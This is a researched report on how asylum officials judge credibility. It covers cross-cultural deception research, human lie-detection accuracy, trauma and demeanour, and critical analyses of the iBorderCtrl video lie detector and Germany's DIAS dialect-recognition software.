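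The interview took place soon after the visit, so these gaps probably have little to do with memory. Leal and colleagues attribute them to communication styles. The anthropologist Edward Hall distinguished low-context cultures, such as Britain's, where speakers spell things out, from high-context cultures, where they leave more for the listener to infer. The study counts Chinese and Arab cultures as high-context. But each group also had its own interviewer, who spoke its language, and differences between the interviewers may explain part of the gap.

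### Truths and lies in different cultures

The restaurant experiment compared truthful pairs with pairs who lied about a mock crime. The researchers sent the truthful pairs to a restaurant for half an hour, then told them on their return that money and a data stick had gone missing and that they were suspects. The lying pairs took the money and the data stick, then claimed to have been at the restaurant. The last column of the table converts the difference between the groups into a probability, using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

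| Pairs | Details when truthful | Details when lying | Chance that a truthful pair gives more than a lying pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 142 | 95 | 78% |
| Arab | 88 | 63 | 66% |
| Chinese | 78 | 61 | 67% |

Truth-tellers gave more detail than liars in every group. But British liars gave more than truthful Arab or Chinese pairs, so an interviewer who judged everyone by a British standard would make serious mistakes. If the scores follow bell curves, flagging pairs who gave fewer than 95 details would catch half of the British liars, but also 19 per cent of the truthful British pairs and about 75 per cent of the truthful Chinese pairs. A separate cut-off for each group would work better, but nobody has measured what is normal in each of the 37 countries whose citizens were involved in the 120 Canadian refusals from which Evans Cameron and colleagues drew their cases.

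The experiment measured 16 verbal cues, including interruptions, jokes and references to people or records that could confirm the story. Twelve differed between the cultural groups, and only five differed between truth-tellers and liars.

Taylor and colleagues compared the kind of detail people gave in true and false accounts. They recruited 320 people through community and religious centres in north-west England, 80 each of Black African, South Asian, White European and White British background. All except the White British participants were first-generation immigrants. Each person wrote one true and one false account in English, either of an experience in the past year or of an opinion, and tried to fool a partner about which was true. A word-counting program calculated how often certain kinds of words appeared in each account.

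When lying about experiences, White British participants used fewer first-person pronouns such as "I" and fewer perceptual details, but more third-person pronouns and social details. Black African participants tended to shift in the opposite direction on all four measures. Taylor and colleagues suggest that people in individualist cultures distance themselves from a lie, while people in collectivist cultures leave their family and friends out of it. Lies about opinions did not show these patterns.

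The shifts were small, with no correlation between cultural group and change in language stronger than 0.25, and an interviewer would probably not notice them. But a program that counts words can detect differences that small, and if its designers calibrated it on White British liars, it would treat the use of "I" as a sign of truthfulness even when a Black African speaker was lying.

In *Complications travel*, Vrij and Vrij combined three experiments to look for a cue that works across cultures. The participants, 608 Russian, South Korean and Hispanic students, described a trip to a city in the past year. The liars had never visited the city, but they had time to prepare and a computer with internet access. Truth-tellers gave more details in all three groups, but the difference was small (0.25 standard deviations overall) and statistically significant only among the Koreans. Even among the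 Koreans, a cut-off based on the number of details classified 63 per cent of truth-tellers as liars, compared with 69 per cent of actual liars.

A measure based on "complications" did much better. A complication is something that makes an event harder to describe than it needs to be, such as a beach so full of stones that it hurt to walk on. Vrij and Vrij divided the number of complications by the total number of complications, common-knowledge details that anyone could supply (such as "we visited the zoo and saw lots of animals") and excuses for not knowing something. The average was 0.64 for truth-tellers and 0.41 for liars. The measure classified 67 to 70 per cent of participants correctly in each group.

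| Cue | What happened across groups |
|---|---|
| Share of complications | Higher in true accounts in all three of Vrij and Vrij's groups, with medium to large effects |
| Total detail | Higher in true accounts in all six groups of students, but with a much weaker effect for trips than for the restaurant |
| Checkable people or records | More common in true accounts overall, but clearly so only among Arab pairs |
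| First-person pronouns | Fewer in White British lies, more in Black African lies |
| Perceptual detail as a share of words | Lower in White British lies, higher in Black African lies |
| Spatial detail | A sign of truth among White British and Arab speakers, but of lying among North African and Pakistani speakers in earlier work by Taylor's group |

The findings on total detail and perceptual detail may differ because researchers measured them differently. Leal and colleagues counted details in spoken accounts, whereas Taylor and colleagues calculated the share of perceptual words in written ones. A liar can say less overall but devote a larger share of the account to sights and sounds. The student experiments also included no participants from Africa, the group that showed the reversal most clearly.

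### From the laboratory to the asylum interview

Some research supports officials who rely on detail. Total detail was the strongest of 19 cues in a meta-analysis that Vrij and Vrij cite. Liars may give less detail because they lack the imagination to invent enough convincing material, or because every detail gives an investigator something to check.

Better interviews can draw out more detail. Vrij et al. (2019) acknowledge in *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview* that cues to deceit are "typically faint and unreliable", and researchers have tried to strengthen them. In one method, the interviewer first plays or reads a model statement, a very detailed account of something unrelated, to show how much information a good answer contains. The method drew more detail from both Russian and South Korean interviewees and made complications in their accounts a better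 sign of truth.

The method could help truthful applicants even if nobody used it to detect lies. In 60 per cent of the Canadian decisions, adjudicators assumed that claimants know what is important for a claim. A model statement would at least show them how much to say. Some of the applicants whom Bögner and colleagues interviewed in London had instead met officials who wanted short answers or cut them off.

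Another remedy is to use a comparable true statement from the same person as a baseline. Bogaard and colleagues tried this in two experiments in 2022, which the American Psychology-Law Society (APLS) has summarised. Trained coders found that truthful statements were more detailed than deceptive ones relative to the baseline, but judges who had the baseline were no better at spotting lies. A suitable baseline would also be hard to find in an asylum case, because an applicant's true description of a bus journey shows little about how they would describe torture.

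Interpreters reduce the detail that reaches the official. Leal and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 10 per cent of the information was lost when an interpreter summarised long answers. In Vrij and Vrij's data, truthful Koreans gave 197 details on average and liars gave 150. A 10 per cent loss would remove about 20 of the 197, more than two-fifths of the gap. If every applicant used an equally good interpreter, truthful accounts would still contain more detail on average, but officials hear some applicants directly and others through interpreters of varying skill. Applicants who do not use an interpreter may face a different problem. Taylor and colleagues cite research by Da Silva and Leach showing that people tend to suspect second-language speakers of lying.

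None of these experiments tested delays of several years. Participants were interviewed on the same day as the restaurant visits and within a year of the trips, while an asylum applicant may be describing an arrest from five or ten years ago. Because people fill gaps in old memories with general knowledge, a true account may lose its odd complications and keep the parts that anyone could have guessed, whereas a liar who has memorised a script need not lose anything. It is not known whether the difference between true and false accounts disappears after several years.

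Detail seems to be a weaker sign of truthfulness when liars can prepare. Vrij and Vrij suspect that the total amount of detail distinguished liars from truth-tellers so poorly in their experiments because liars had time to plan and could borrow details from trips they had really made. A person with an invented asylum claim could borrow details from a relative's arrest and would have much longer to rehearse.

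Coaching can also add false details to a true claim. A British lawyer interviewed for *The texture of narrative dilemmas* described boys, some of them shepherds with very little education, who had seen their fathers murdered. Someone may then have told them that the murders would not get them asylum and that they needed a torture story. Such a boy might give few details of the torture because he had made it up, or because it had happened and he could not bear to talk about it, but neither explanation casts doubt on his father's murder.

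The effect of schooling is largely unknown. The participants in the experiments by Leal and colleagues and by Vrij and Vrij were university students, and those in the study by Taylor and colleagues could write two accounts in English. Dates and times are a particular concern because decision-makers often doubt claimants who cannot say when something happened or in what order, according to the *Baseline Paper Series*, psychological evidence prepared for refugee hearings by the RSD Psychology Evidence Group. Professionals in the British study had worked with people who remembered the season they fled but not the month.

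Even among students, the number of details about time varied more by culture than by honesty. British pairs in the restaurant experiment averaged 11.4 such details and Arab pairs 4.9, a gap of 6.5. The gap between truth-tellers and liars was 3.0.

The share of complications avoids some of these problems, because a person who says little can still score highly. But traumatised applicants may score badly for other reasons. Suppose a woman's account of her detention contains six complications, three common-knowledge details and one excuse for not knowing something, which Vrij and Vrij call a "self-handicapping strategy". She scores 6/10, or 0.6, close to the truth-tellers' average. If PTSD leads her to leave out three of the complications, describe two more things in general terms and say twice that she cannot remember, her score falls to 3/11, or 0.27, well below the average liar's. Vrij and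 Vrij did not test anyone on memories of persecution, and they note that only their own laboratory had tested the measure, and only on stories about travel.

Even without the complications of trauma, the measure would make many mistakes. If one claim in five were fabricated and the measure were as accurate as it was among the Koreans, then in every 1,000 claims it would flag 135 of the 200 fabricated ones and 216 of the 800 truthful ones.

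An applicant who cannot remember something may also be doubted whether or not they explain why. In 67 per cent of the Canadian decisions, adjudicators assumed that people can explain their own memory, motives and behaviour. A man who cannot say why he has forgotten the second week of his detention does not meet that expectation. If he explains that the guards beat him unconscious, his explanation could count as a sign of lying under the laboratory scoring scheme.

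## Demeanour as a sign of lying, and the iBorderCtrl lie detector

An applicant with a consistent and detailed account can still lose an official's trust by looking away, hesitating or showing too little emotion. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people can detect lies from behaviour. Engineers have tried to automate the task, and one prominent European attempt was iBorderCtrl, a research project that the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019. Its developers designed it for border checks on travellers, and it did not decide asylum claims. But it relied on the assumption that lying changes how people look, as does an official who watches an applicant's face for signs of lying.

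### How often people are right

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. The judges had no training or equipment, and saw, heard or read statements by strangers, usually half of them lies. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements and 47 per cent of the lies.

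The average judge therefore disbelieved 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If 200 of every 1,000 claims were fabricated, an official who did as well as these judges would disbelieve 94 of the fabricated claims and 312 of the 800 truthful ones. A more suspicious official would catch more liars but also disbelieve more truthful people. In the experiments, accuracy varied little from study to study, while the judges' level of suspicion varied more.

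The laboratory judges saw equal numbers of true and false accounts, which most asylum offices probably don't. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, taking into account this artificial balance and people's tendency to believe what they hear.

Seeing the speaker helped very little. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5 per cent of the time, those who only listened 53 per cent, and those who did both 54 per cent. Judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who saw and heard the speaker. An official who decided from a good transcript would probably lose little ability to spot lies, and could not hold an applicant's posture against them.

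Applicants have a strong motive to be believed, and this may count against them. People watching silent video believed 54 per cent of statements from speakers with little or no incentive to be believed, but only 47 per cent from speakers who had one. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people picture a liar as anxious and tormented, and that anyone afraid of being disbelieved therefore looks like one. Motivation did not affect how truthful speakers sounded. The comparison is between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

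In 19 studies, professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists were no more accurate than non-experts who judged the same statements. Across the wider set of studies, professionals were more suspicious than non-experts. Asylum officials have particularly little chance to improve with practice, because they rarely find out whether they were right.

Accuracy also stayed within a few points of 50 per cent in studies of high-stakes lies, which address the objection that laboratory lies are trivial while an asylum claim can be a matter of life and death. It was in the same range in studies of people who had known each other for a long time. Researchers occasionally report rates of about 70 per cent. Bond and DePaulo found that these rates came from tests with few statements or from only some of the judges, and they consider chance the most plausible explanation.

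### What people believe about liars

In most countries, the most common belief about liars is that they avoid eye contact. For *A World of Lies* (2006), the Global Deception Research Team, a group of 90 researchers, asked 2,320 people in 58 countries how they can tell when someone is lying. Participants could answer freely, and 64 per cent said that liars avoid eye contact. This was the most common answer in 51 of the countries. Nervousness came second overall, at 28 per cent.

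The team then gave a questionnaire to 40 people in each of 63 countries. Seventy-two per cent said that liars make less eye contact than usual, and 65 per cent said that they shift their posture more. In the United Arab Emirates, only 20 per cent had mentioned gaze unprompted, the lowest share of any country surveyed, but 65 per cent agreed with the idea when the questionnaire suggested it. Worldwide, 62 per cent thought that liars tell longer stories than usual, although in experiments truth-tellers usually give more detail.

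The surveys measured beliefs, mostly those of students, and could not show whether the beliefs are true. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues combined the research on 158 possible cues and found that most had no link to lying and that gaze aversion had hardly any. Some liars may even look at the listener more. *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* (Khan, Crockett and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of travellers in which people who lied about their plans made more deliberate eye contact than people who told the truth. This makes sense if liars know that others expect them to look away.

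The Global Deception Research Team suggests that the belief survives because it is useful to parents, who want children to think that lies bring shame and are easy to spot. That is speculative. There is some evidence for another part of the explanation, that truthful people become uncomfortable when they sense suspicion, and their discomfort then seems to confirm it.

People worldwide believe that liars make less eye contact than usual, but the usual amount varies from place to place, so the belief can lead to different mistakes. If an applicant learned as a child to lower his eyes before people in authority, an official from elsewhere may mistake his politeness for evasion.

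### Judges and speakers from different cultures

Charles Bond, who later organised the worldwide surveys, tested lie detection across cultures with colleagues in 1990. They videotaped Americans and Jordanians telling lies and truths, then had other Americans and Jordanians judge the recordings from nonverbal behaviour. Judges in each country had some success detecting lies by speakers from their own country but could not detect lies by speakers from the other. Yet judges in both countries thought people were lying if they avoided eye contact or paused while speaking.

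These results suggest that any slight signs of lying people notice in their compatriots may not help them judge foreigners. They do not show that people disbelieve foreigners more often, since judgments can be inaccurate without leaning towards disbelief. The experiment covered only two countries, so it cannot show how well a German official would judge an Eritrean or an Afghan.

Unfamiliarity may explain part of the difficulty. Bond and colleagues found in 1992 that people tend to take odd behaviour as a sign of deception. An official who doesn't know how people usually behave in the applicant's country can't easily tell what is odd.

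More recent work has begun to include non-Western observers. Dando, Sandham and colleagues point out that research on lie detection still comes mainly from North America and Western Europe, and that cultural differences in behaviour can make observers too quick to suspect lying. They asked native Arabic speakers to judge a forensic interview conducted in Arabic. Such a study can show how Arabic speakers judge one another, but it doesn't test the usual situation in a European asylum office, where the official and the applicant come from different cultures and speak through an interpreter.

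### How signs of trauma change the judgment

The behaviour that people expect from liars overlaps with symptoms of PTSD. During flashbacks, people may look away, move their limbs more or stare at a fixed point as though watching the event again. In *The importance of looking credible*, Rogers, Fox and Herlihy (2014) predicted that such behaviour would make an asylum seeker seem less credible.

For the study, an actor of Middle Eastern appearance performed the same asylum interview in four ways, using a script based on a torture survivor's published story. One version included behaviour typical of PTSD, another behaviour associated with lying, the third both, and the fourth little of either. Each of 118 students at a British university watched one version and rated the man and his story from 1 (most credible) to 10 (least credible).

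| Behaviour in the interview | Average rating (lower is more credible) |
|---|---|
| PTSD only | 4.51 |
| Lying only | 5.52 |
| Little of either | 5.56 |
| Both | 6.38 |

The prediction failed. The students found the man most credible when he showed only signs of PTSD and least credible when he showed both kinds of behaviour. Only the difference between these two versions was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

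The students' comments suggest that they were checking whether his emotions matched his story. Those who saw the version with little of either behaviour often complained that he was not upset enough. Students also interpreted the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the PTSD version, most students who mentioned his hesitations attributed them to trauma, but in the mixed version students usually took similar hesitations as signs that he was making things up. Several students believed the man because he shook, while one decided he was lying because the shaking stopped when he moved on from the traumatic events.

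Visible distress may therefore help an applicant, at least with observers like these. This could disadvantage people whose trauma looks different. PTSD can leave people emotionally numb, and survivors of sexual torture are especially likely to show avoidance. Clinicians also see refugees who express distress mainly through physical complaints. Rogers and colleagues did not test a version of the interview in which the applicant appeared numb or physically ill, so they could not measure the size of the disadvantage.

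In the mixed version, the actor had to imagine a man who had suffered real trauma but was lying about other things because he did not qualify for asylum, so students who doubted him were partly right. But real accounts can also be mixed, because traffickers sometimes force people to lie about their journeys and coached applicants may add a false story to a true one. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, officials may be especially likely to reject everything such people say, including the true part.

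The study used one actor, one story and mostly white psychology students with an average age of 20. Two people who checked the recordings also saw some of the lying behaviour in the PTSD version, so the two kinds of behaviour were not fully separate. Officials may react differently from students. In a 2006 study that Rogers and colleagues cite, emotional display did not influence Norwegian court judges the way it influences lay people.

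### Earlier lie detectors

Machines also have a poor record of detecting lies. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) describes a US National Research Council review of the polygraph, which records signs of stress such as pulse and breathing. The council concluded in 2003 that even if the polygraph worked as well as its sellers claimed, it would produce too many false positives to be useful for screening groups with few liars.

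Voice analysers have done worse. They are supposed to detect tiny tremors that stress produces in the voice, but in one rigorous test an analyser identified only 15 per cent of deceptive subjects. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million over three years testing another before deciding that it was not useful. Newer programs that learn patterns from recorded speech have reached about 67 per cent on a standard set of truths and lies. However, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, found little such research on languages other than English.

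Border agencies have also tried using cameras to detect lying. In 2011 the UK Border Agency tested a system designed to detect stress and deception from facial movements and heat patterns. Researchers tested AVATAR, an automated interviewer that tracks eye movements, on the southern US border, and tried an early version with European border guards. Little is known about the results. Khan and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a program that used heat patterns around the eyes did no better than chance on people it had not been trained on.

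### How iBorderCtrl turned video into a score

The EU gave iBorderCtrl €4.5 million through its Horizon 2020 research programme. As AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* explains, the project combined technologies including biometric checks, document checks, risk assessment and social media analysis. Travellers from outside the EU were to register online before their journey and answer questions on webcam from an avatar, a computer-generated border guard. A human guard would receive the results at the border. The project included pilot tests at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

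O'Shea and colleagues, who developed the lie detector, write that it relied on neural networks. These programs learn from labelled examples by adjusting their internal settings so that their output better matches the labels.

1. The system recorded a separate video of each answer, at 30 frames a second.
2. Neural networks located objects such as the head and each eye in every frame.
3. Pattern detectors recorded the state of each object, for example whether the left eye was closed or half closed.
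4. The software summarised a second of video at a time as 38 numbers about the eyes, the face, the angle of the head and other features. It ignored any second in which it could not find the face and both eyes.
5. A final neural network converted these numbers into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).
6. The system averaged the scores across the answer. It labelled an average of 0.05 or more deceptive, −0.05 or less truthful, and anything in between unknown.

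An answer's score *D* is the average of the scores *d*₁ to *d*ₙ for its *n* usable seconds, so *D* = (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ)/*n*. Suppose a five-second answer has scores of 0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.08, so the system labels the answer deceptive. If the last score were −0.4 instead, the average would be −0.06 and the system would label the answer truthful. A blink or a turn of the head in one second could therefore change the label of a short answer.

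The developers also planned for the avatar to change its manner from question to question according to the deception scores. If a wrong score made the avatar less friendly, a truthful traveller might become uncomfortable, and the system might then score that discomfort as further deception. O'Shea and colleagues did not test for this effect, because they used a still picture of the avatar and had a person behind the scenes play each question.

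### The volunteers who acted as travellers

The training data came from 32 volunteers, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 30. Fifteen played honest travellers. They packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered 13 questions about themselves, a friend or relative, and what was in the case. The other 17 learned a false identity and had a prohibited item hidden in their luggage. Depending on the scenario, the item was a test tube that supposedly contained an infectious disease, a packet of soap powder that stood in for drugs, or something such as seeds.

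| | Honest role | Lying role |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 12 | 10 |
| Women | 3 | 7 |
| White European | 9 | 13 |
| Asian or Arabic | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 17 |

No volunteer both lied and told the truth, so the network could learn differences between two sets of people as well as differences between truth and lies. Sex is the clearest example. A rule that classified every woman as lying and every man as truthful would be right about 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59 per cent, without using anyone's behaviour. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the volunteer's sex was one of the 38 numbers the network received.

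The experiment also did not separate lying from fear. The researchers designed the lying scenarios to be emotionally intense to varying degrees, and some of the volunteers who lied watched a video about turning the disease into a weapon. The honest volunteers had nothing to worry about. A network trained on these recordings might learn to recognise nervous people rather than liars, and many honest travellers are nervous at a border.

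Acted lies differ from real ones in other ways. The volunteers lied because the researchers told them to, and nobody would turn them back or arrest them if they failed. They also had to remember an identity they had only just learned. A smuggler may have used a false name for months and answer without effort, while an honest traveller with a sick child or an expired visa may be frightened and distracted. The volunteers' lies are weak evidence about how either would behave.

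### What the accuracy figures show

O'Shea and colleagues tested the network in two ways. In the first, they randomly divided the one-second summaries into training and test data. The best network correctly classified about 97 per cent of both the honest and the deceptive test data. But the training data included other moments from the same people's interviews, so the network could partly rely on recognising the person.

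The test data may also have been nearly identical to some of the training data. The 32 interviews yielded 86,586 one-second summaries. If none of these overlapped, each volunteer would have supplied about 45 minutes of video, which is implausibly long for questions such as "What is your first name?" The summaries therefore probably overlapped heavily, and two that shared most of their frames could have been divided between the training and test data.

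In a second, fairer test, the researchers trained the network on 30 volunteers and tested it on the remaining two, one honest and one lying. They repeated this with nine randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy fell to 76 per cent for honest volunteers and 74 per cent for liars. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 10 to 100 per cent.

These averages are very uncertain because they come from only nine pairs. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 57 to 94 per cent for honest volunteers, and from 47 to 100 per cent for liars. The combined score across the pairs was better than guessing, but the developers had adjusted the cut-offs for the labels by hand using data from the same experiment, so the test was not wholly independent.

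The individual results also fit the suspicion that the network had learned something about sex.

| Volunteers tested | Number of tests | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest men | 8 | 80% |
| Honest women | 1 | 38% |
| Lying men | 4 | 57% |
| Lying women | 5 | 87% |

The network did well on honest men and lying women, and badly on lying men and the one honest woman. This pattern would appear if the network partly treated being a woman as a sign of lying. The sample is far too small to prove that it did, but the developers could have checked by changing only the recorded sex in the data. The network's average accuracy was almost the same for honest volunteers in the two ethnic categories (75 and 76 per cent), but with only four and five tests this is little reassurance.

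Even if accuracy at a border matched the laboratory figures, most flagged travellers could be honest. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 travellers lie and the rates apply to whole interviews. The system would flag about seven of the liars and 242 honest travellers, so 97 per cent of the people it flagged would be telling the truth. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also object to mass screening on these grounds and conclude that iBorderCtrl's lie detector was very unlikely to work in practice.

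### The developers' case

O'Shea and colleagues accept that no single gesture reveals a lie. They argue that a neural network can combine dozens of small movements in ways a human observer cannot, and that it does not need a correct psychological theory to do so. They also point out that people get tired and disagree with one another, and that an interview before the journey could save time at the border.

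The idea is reasonable, and poor human performance doesn't prove that a face contains no usable information. Khan and colleagues cite a program that correctly classified 65 to 75 per cent of videos from real trials and did better than people. But that program used the speakers' words as well as their gestures, so it doesn't show that facial movements alone are enough. A network with no theory of lying also depends entirely on its examples. If lying coincides with fear or with the speaker's sex in those examples, the network can't separate them.

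The cross-cultural findings make the small sample a more serious problem. If Americans and Jordanians could not detect one another's lies, a network trained on 22 white Europeans and 10 people described as "Asian/Arabic" may not work on travellers from elsewhere. Results for the broad "Asian/Arabic" category cannot show whether the network works for Arabs in general, or for Syrians or Moroccans in particular. Its developers would need to test it on each main group of travellers.

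People with PTSD present another difficulty, since the detector tracked eye and head movements that trauma can affect. The students in the British experiment could decide that a man was hesitating because he was traumatised, but the network could only return a verdict of truthful, deceptive or unknown.

O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged some of these weaknesses. They described the work as a first stage, said they had too little training data, and warned that the imbalance in sex and ethnicity might affect the results. They expected a larger and more varied sample to improve accuracy. It might well, but if all the volunteers were still acting, it would not show how the system performs on real lies.

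The developers also stressed that people would stay in charge. Intelligent Automation Network's *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?* says that the system would give a risk score and border guards would make the final decision. According to Khan and colleagues, the prototype gave less mature tools little influence on the overall risk score and left out results based on poor-quality data. These limits would reduce the harm from a wrong score. But a guard who sees the warning "deceptive" may question the traveller more harshly, and has no independent way to check what the network detected.

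This concern would be greater in an asylum office, where there is usually less evidence to check a score against. *Technology-related Risks to the Right to Asylum* (Westerling, 2022) argues that officials tend to trust data from digital tools too much, which can in practice increase what an applicant has to prove. iBorderCtrl's questions were about names, relatives and luggage, and nobody tested whether its scores could indicate lying when a person was describing torture.

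### Breyer's court case and the end of the project

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked to see the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, withheld much of the material to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved. Breyer sued the agency in 2019.

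The EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour in December 2021. It held that the agency could not withhold general discussion of the ethics and legality of such technologies, but could withhold commercially sensitive material about iBorderCtrl itself. Breyer appealed for fuller access, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. Outsiders therefore have to judge the lie detector's accuracy largely from what its developers chose to publish.

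The project ended in August 2019, and the lie detector did not become part of routine checks at EU borders. Some of its developers continued the research. In their 2021 paper, Khan and colleagues again asked volunteers to play honest or deceptive travellers with suitcases, and found that eye movements helped their programs more than other facial movements did. They cautioned that their observations "should not be interpreted as scientific conclusions".

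## Germany's software for recognising an applicant's dialect

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software called DIAS to estimate where asylum applicants come from based on their speech. The software analyses dialect, not signs of lying, but officials compare its result with what the applicant has told them, so it can affect whether they believe the rest of the account. Unlike iBorderCtrl, DIAS is part of routine asylum work.

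Officials test an applicant's claimed origin because they assess risk by examining conditions in the country of origin. If a man says he is Syrian and the official decides that he is Tunisian, his fear of the Syrian army no longer supports his claim. Many applicants have no passport, and dialect is often the only indication of origin apart from their own statements, according to the federal government (Bundesregierung) in *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018). Most published figures on DIAS come from the government's written answers to members of parliament.

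### From a telephone call to a report in the file

Under the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, an internal BAMF instruction, staff can request a speech sample from applicants aged 14 or over who have no valid passport, or whose documents or claimed origin staff doubt. The procedure usually takes place when the person files the claim. Juliane Beck's analysis *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes most of it.

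1. The official enters the applicant's file number, as BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022) instructs, and calls an internal telephone number.
2. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two to three minutes in their mother tongue.
3. The software converts the recording into numbers. Some form an "i-vector", a compact summary of how the person's speech sounds differ from an average built from many speakers. Others record how often each sound occurs and how the person constructs sentences.
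4. The software compares these numbers with statistical models of the dialects it knows.
5. It gives a percentage for each dialect, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi.
6. A PDF report with the percentages and the length of the recording goes into the file, where the interviewer can read it before the asylum interview.

DIAS covers five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf), plus Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. It can also return "other language" or "other dialect".

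The percentages show how well the recording fits each model, not the probability that the applicant comes from a particular country. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so even a perfect result could not distinguish a Syrian from a Jordanian. The result could make a false claim look true as easily as it could cast doubt on a true one.

### What the published figures show

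BAMF's use of the software grew quickly after 2020, and about one report in five did not support what the applicant had said.

| Period | Uses | Share of reports that did not support the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 to 11 November 2018 | 6,284 | 18% |
| 2020 | 9,923 | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% |
| January to June 2023 | 22,947 | 19% |

The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the Bundesregierung's August 2022 answer, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. The later ones come from its *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, from November 2023. Part of the growth probably came from Dari, Farsi and Pashto, which BAMF added in July 2022.

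The government has also published accuracy figures, but they are hard to reconcile. *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2017) put the error rate at about 20 per cent. Later government answers give a recognition rate and deny that an error rate exists, on the grounds that the software's result is only a hint.

| Date of answer | Published accuracy |
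|---|---|
| December 2017 | Error rate of about 20% |
| December 2018 | About 85% correct on average, over 90% for Levantine |
| August 2022 | About 80% for Arabic from 2017 to 2020 and 85% after retraining in 2021; 73% for Dari and Farsi; 78% for Pashto |
| November 2023 | About 87% for Arabic after further training |

The answers from 2018 and 2022 contradict each other on how accurate the software was in 2018. The Bundesregierung said in 2018 that BAMF measured accuracy on several hundred Arabic recordings that were checked by language experts and were not part of the model. This is a sensible test, but real applicants may speak for less time, over a worse line or in a less typical dialect.

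Some applicants lie about where they come from, so the share of unsupportive reports is not an error rate either. A rough calculation shows that most of the mismatches could still concern truthful people. It assumes that DIAS contradicts 13 per cent of truthful applicants and 87 per cent of those who lie about their origin, in line with the 2023 recognition rate. For 19 per cent of all reports to be unsupportive, about 8 per cent of applicants would have to be lying. Among 1,000 applicants, the software would then contradict about 119 truthful people and 71 liars, so truthful applicants would account for 63 per cent of the mismatches.

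The true share could be much higher or lower, partly because officials decide whether a report supports the applicant and enter the answer by hand, usually after the interview. By November 2018, officials in Heidelberg had marked only 2 of 354 reports as unsupportive. Even if every applicant had been truthful, software that was wrong 15 per cent of the time should have misclassified about 53 of them. Some of the wrongly identified dialects may still have been compatible with the claimed country, or officials may have disregarded results they thought were mistaken. In Eisenhüttenstadt, officials marked 61 of 112 reports as unsupportive. Half of the samples from that office came from Sudanese and Chadian applicants, and the software had no specific model for their dialects.

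### How a truthful applicant gets the wrong result

The figures by nationality suggest that missing dialects are a serious problem.

| Recorded nationality | Unsupportive reports, 2021 | Unsupportive reports, January to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algerian | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Iraqi | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syrian | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egyptian | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudanese | 46.2% | 70.6% |
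| Yemeni | 8.7% | 72.2% |

Sudanese Arabic is not among the five dialect groups, so the software has to assign a Sudanese speaker to another group or return "other dialect". Either result can look like a mismatch. The rise for Yemenis is so abrupt that a change in honesty is unlikely to explain it. Retraining may have changed how the software classified them, but the numbers may also be very small. The German government gave only percentages, and those for 2022 could come from as few as 18 Yemenis and 17 Sudanese.

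More training data does not necessarily solve the problem. The Levantine model was trained on 6,680 recordings and the Maghrebi model on 1,823, yet Syrians had many more mismatches than Moroccans or Algerians. Maghrebi Arabic is unusually distinct, which probably makes it easier to recognise. People from other countries also have a reason to pose as Syrians, because Syrians have had a good chance of protection. But many truthful Syrians don't speak like people from Damascus. Someone from Deir ez-Zor, in the east, may sound closer to an Iraqi, while a Kurd may have learned Arabic only at school. BAMF was planning a Kurdish model in 2022, but the list of languages it gave in 2023 did not include Kurdish.

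National borders rarely match dialect borders. Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which supplied most of BAMF's training recordings. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he said that drawing sharp lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stressed that he was no expert on these languages. The published recognition rate for Dari and Farsi is 73 per cent, which is better than his remark suggests but still means the software gets more than one recording in four wrong.

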